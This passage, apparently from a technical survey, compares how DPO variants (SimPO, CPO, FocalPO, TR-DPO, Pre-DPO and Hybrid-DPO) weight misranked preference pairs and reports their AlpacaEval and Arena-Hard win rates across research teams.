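The recommended ranges are 2 to 2.5 for β and 0.5 to 1.5 for $m$. With $m$ = 1, the policy ranks a pair correctly by average log-probability exactly when the loss on that pair is below 1.313. DPO has a different threshold for each misranked pair, and if the deficit is large, the threshold can be too low for training to reach.

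SimPO's effect on the running pair depends on the lengths of the answers. If both have 50 tokens, the loss starts at 1.62 and falls to 1.313 at the flip. If the preferred answer has 58 tokens and the other has 40, the pair is already correctly ranked under SimPO, because the preferred answer has the higher average log-probability per token. Training still widens the gap between the averages until it exceeds the target, but the loss does not require the ranking by summed log-probability to flip.

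SimPO improves rankings by its own measure. Meng and colleagues report that models trained with SimPO rank held-out pairs by likelihood more accurately than models trained with DPO, and Deng and colleagues also find higher accuracy for SimPO (78%) than for DPO (64.7%). On Mistral 7B after ordinary fine-tuning, SimPO also had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO (21.5% against 15.1%).

But SimPO changes three things at once, so these gains don't show that the reference model was the obstacle. Meng and colleagues found that removing the division by length made the model write longer and worse answers. They also found that raising the target margin, which pushes the preferred and rejected answers further apart, improved the model's answers at first and then made them worse.

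Contrastive Preference Optimization, which shares the abbreviation CPO with Yang and colleagues' method, is a more direct test. It drops the reference model but keeps summed log-probabilities, and adds a loss that raises the likelihood of the preferred answer. In Meng and colleagues' tests on the same Mistral model, its length-controlled win rate was 9.8%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. Yuan and colleagues also found it below DPO by this measure on all four of their models, though it sometimes did better on Arena-Hard or by raw win rate. Dropping the reference model is evidently not enough to improve length-controlled win rates. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, which scaled the reference margin down to zero, higher ranking accuracy also did not reliably bring a higher win rate.

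Comparing this method with Hybrid-DPO suggests why. Apart from the extra loss on preferred answers, the two treat misranked pairs identically, but they differ on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. If such a pair has a reference margin of +50 and β = 0.1, Hybrid-DPO gives it a starting weight of 0.50, while the loss without a reference gives it 0.0067. With a summed loss and no reference, the model therefore learns very little from pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, and training concentrates on misranked pairs, many of which have long preferred answers. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, Contrastive Preference Optimization produced the longest answers, averaging 2,169 against 1,896 for DPO.

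Dropping the reference also removes the explicit limit on how far the policy can move. Meng and colleagues report that the KL divergence still stayed low, which they attribute to a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of large models. The reference model may therefore be less important for limiting the policy's movement in short runs with a small learning rate than the theory implies.

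### How far win rates vary between teams

Several teams have measured DPO and SimPO on similar models with AlpacaEval 2. The length-controlled win rates they report differ by more than most of the improvements claimed for new methods.

| Team | Mistral 7B, fine-tuned: DPO | SimPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 15.1% | 21.5% | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20.6% | 21.5% | 48.2% | 53.7% |
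| Yuan and colleagues | 22.6% | 27.3% | 40.9% | 46.0% |
| Yang and colleagues | – | – | 25.1% | 25.9% |

Liu and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the same preference dataset as Yang and colleagues, but the two teams' DPO scores differ by 23 points. Much of the gap must come from the evaluation, because the untrained Llama model scores 26.0% in Meng and colleagues' tests and 13.5% in Yang and colleagues'. Only comparisons within a team are therefore useful, and SimPO beats DPO in all seven of these, by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

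### FocalPO

FocalPO seems to take the opposite course from Hybrid-DPO. Liu and colleagues wanted DPO to spend less effort on pairs it struggles to rank, so they multiply the loss by a factor that shrinks on those pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,p^{\kappa}\log p, \qquad p = \sigma\big(\beta(M_\theta - M_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

In FocalPO, $p$ depends on the implicit reward, which is zero for every pair at the start of training. The running pair therefore gets the same initial weight as a pair that the reference model ranks correctly. As training raises the running pair's margin, its weight falls slightly more slowly than under DPO. When the ranking flips, the weight is 56% of its initial value, compared with 54% under DPO. FocalPO doesn't neglect the reference model's errors, so an improvement from it would not be evidence against correcting them to get better answers. A single loss could both give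 less weight to pairs that training has pushed in the wrong direction, as FocalPO does, and give more weight to pairs that the reference model misranks, as Hybrid-DPO does.

The change is also very small. Liu and colleagues' loss multiplies DPO's weight on a pair by $p^{\kappa}(1 + \kappa\log p)$, with κ set to 0.05. This factor is 0.93 at the start of training. If β is 0.01, as in their Mistral run, the factor is 0.95 for a pair whose margin has risen by 50 and 0.91 for one whose margin has fallen by 50.

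At κ = 0.05, FocalPO gives the most weight to pairs with an implicit reward margin of about −2.2, although it is described as giving the most weight to pairs with a margin near zero. The weight is 0.71 at the peak and 0.47 at zero. FocalPO therefore still favours pairs with a moderately wrong implicit reward, but less strongly than DPO does.

| Model | DPO, length-controlled | FocalPO, length-controlled | DPO, Arena-Hard | FocalPO, Arena-Hard |
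|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 20.6% | 22.5% | 16.4% | 17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 48.2% | 54.7% | 33.1% | 34.6% |

The 6.5-point gain on Llama is surprisingly large for such a small change to the weights, although Liu and colleagues chose the learning rate separately for each method. In their own comparison, Yuan and colleagues found that FocalPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO on all four models, by 0.8 to 4.2 points. Hybrid-DPO did better still, but it used an improved reference and an extra margin.

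The variant that emphasised wrong pairs did worse than DPO, but it used an exponent of 1, twenty times the exponent in FocalPO. The two variants therefore differ in how strongly they weight pairs as well as in which pairs they emphasise.

A fairer test of the opposite approach to Hybrid-DPO would start reducing the weight of pairs with a negative reference margin at the first training step. If win rates rose while ranking accuracy stayed flat, that would be good evidence that better writing does not depend on correcting the model's rankings of those pairs, or that many of their labels are wrong.

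### Moving or improving the reference model

Trust-Region DPO (TR-DPO) keeps the DPO loss but updates the reference model during training so that it stays close to the policy. Suppose DPO has raised the running pair's margin from −10 to −6 at β = 0.1, and the policy then becomes the reference. The implicit reward returns to zero, the loss to 0.693, and the weight rises from 0.40 to 0.50. Two more rises of 4 take the margin to +2, and if the reference changes again between them, the weight never falls below 0.40.

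Updating the reference during training removes much of the fading of the gradient, but it also loosens the KL penalty. At 70% agreement, DPO's optimum for the pair in the running example is a margin of −1.53. If training reached that optimum and restarted with the resulting model as the reference, the next optimum would be +6.9. Even a 55% majority would flip the pair after five such rounds, since each adds 2.01 to the margin. Flips under a moving reference could therefore come from faster training or from the looser KL penalty. Logged implicit reward accuracy would also be misleading, because it restarts with every update.

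In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, TR-DPO beat DPO on all four models, by 1.4 to 7.5 points after controlling for length. The comparison doesn't include ranking accuracy for TR-DPO, so it can't show whether rankings were reversed or the model improved in another way.

Pre-DPO, the method by Pan and colleagues that trains twice, changes the reference only once. If the first run raised the running pair's margin to −6, the second run starts from −10 with a reference margin of −6. The pair then flips when its loss falls to 0.437 instead of 0.313, and the weight at the flip is 0.35 instead of 0.27. If the first run lowered the margin to −14, the flip becomes harder because the loss must fall to 0.220. Pre-DPO therefore helps with misranked pairs only where ordinary DPO had already raised the margin.

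A better reference model also helps Hybrid-DPO. In the ablation on the two Llama models, replacing the SimPO-trained reference with the ordinary fine-tuned one lowered the average score by 4.1 points, nearly as much as clipping alone raised it. The SimPO-trained reference still misranked about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, so it probably doesn't help mainly by ranking individual pairs correctly. It may help by providing more useful differences in margin between pairs, which determine how much weight each pair receives.

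### Training on the model's own answers

Fresh answers might avoid the problem, because a model should have no strong bias against text it has just written. Meng and colleagues had instruction-tuned models write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst as a pair. They built these pairs once, before training.

The reference model still misranks many pairs of answers that it generated itself. Sampled answers differ in length and wording, so their log-probabilities vary widely. If a judge's preference were unrelated to likelihood, the judge would prefer the less probable answer half the time. Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct misranked nearly half of the pairs in a dataset whose answers, according to Liu and colleagues, came from that same model.

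The data can still improve what the model writes. Training with DPO on its own answers raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 17.1% to 26.8%. Training the fine-tuned Mistral base model with DPO on the original UltraFeedback answers raised its rate from 8.4% to 15.1%. The starting models differ, so the larger gain may not come from the data. Meng and colleagues also report much better results when a stronger reward model chose the pairs, which changes the labels but not the source of the answers.

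Iterative training repeats DPO with new answers from the improved policy. In Lin and colleagues' runs, two further rounds helped much more when the pairs were chosen using an explicit reward model than when they were chosen using the implicit reward. Tang and colleagues' online policies produced better answers while classifying stored pairs at about chance. Fresh data seem to help without correcting old rankings. Counting reversed rankings on the original pairs would miss most of the change, because after several rounds the policy may rarely produce answers like the ones in those pairs.
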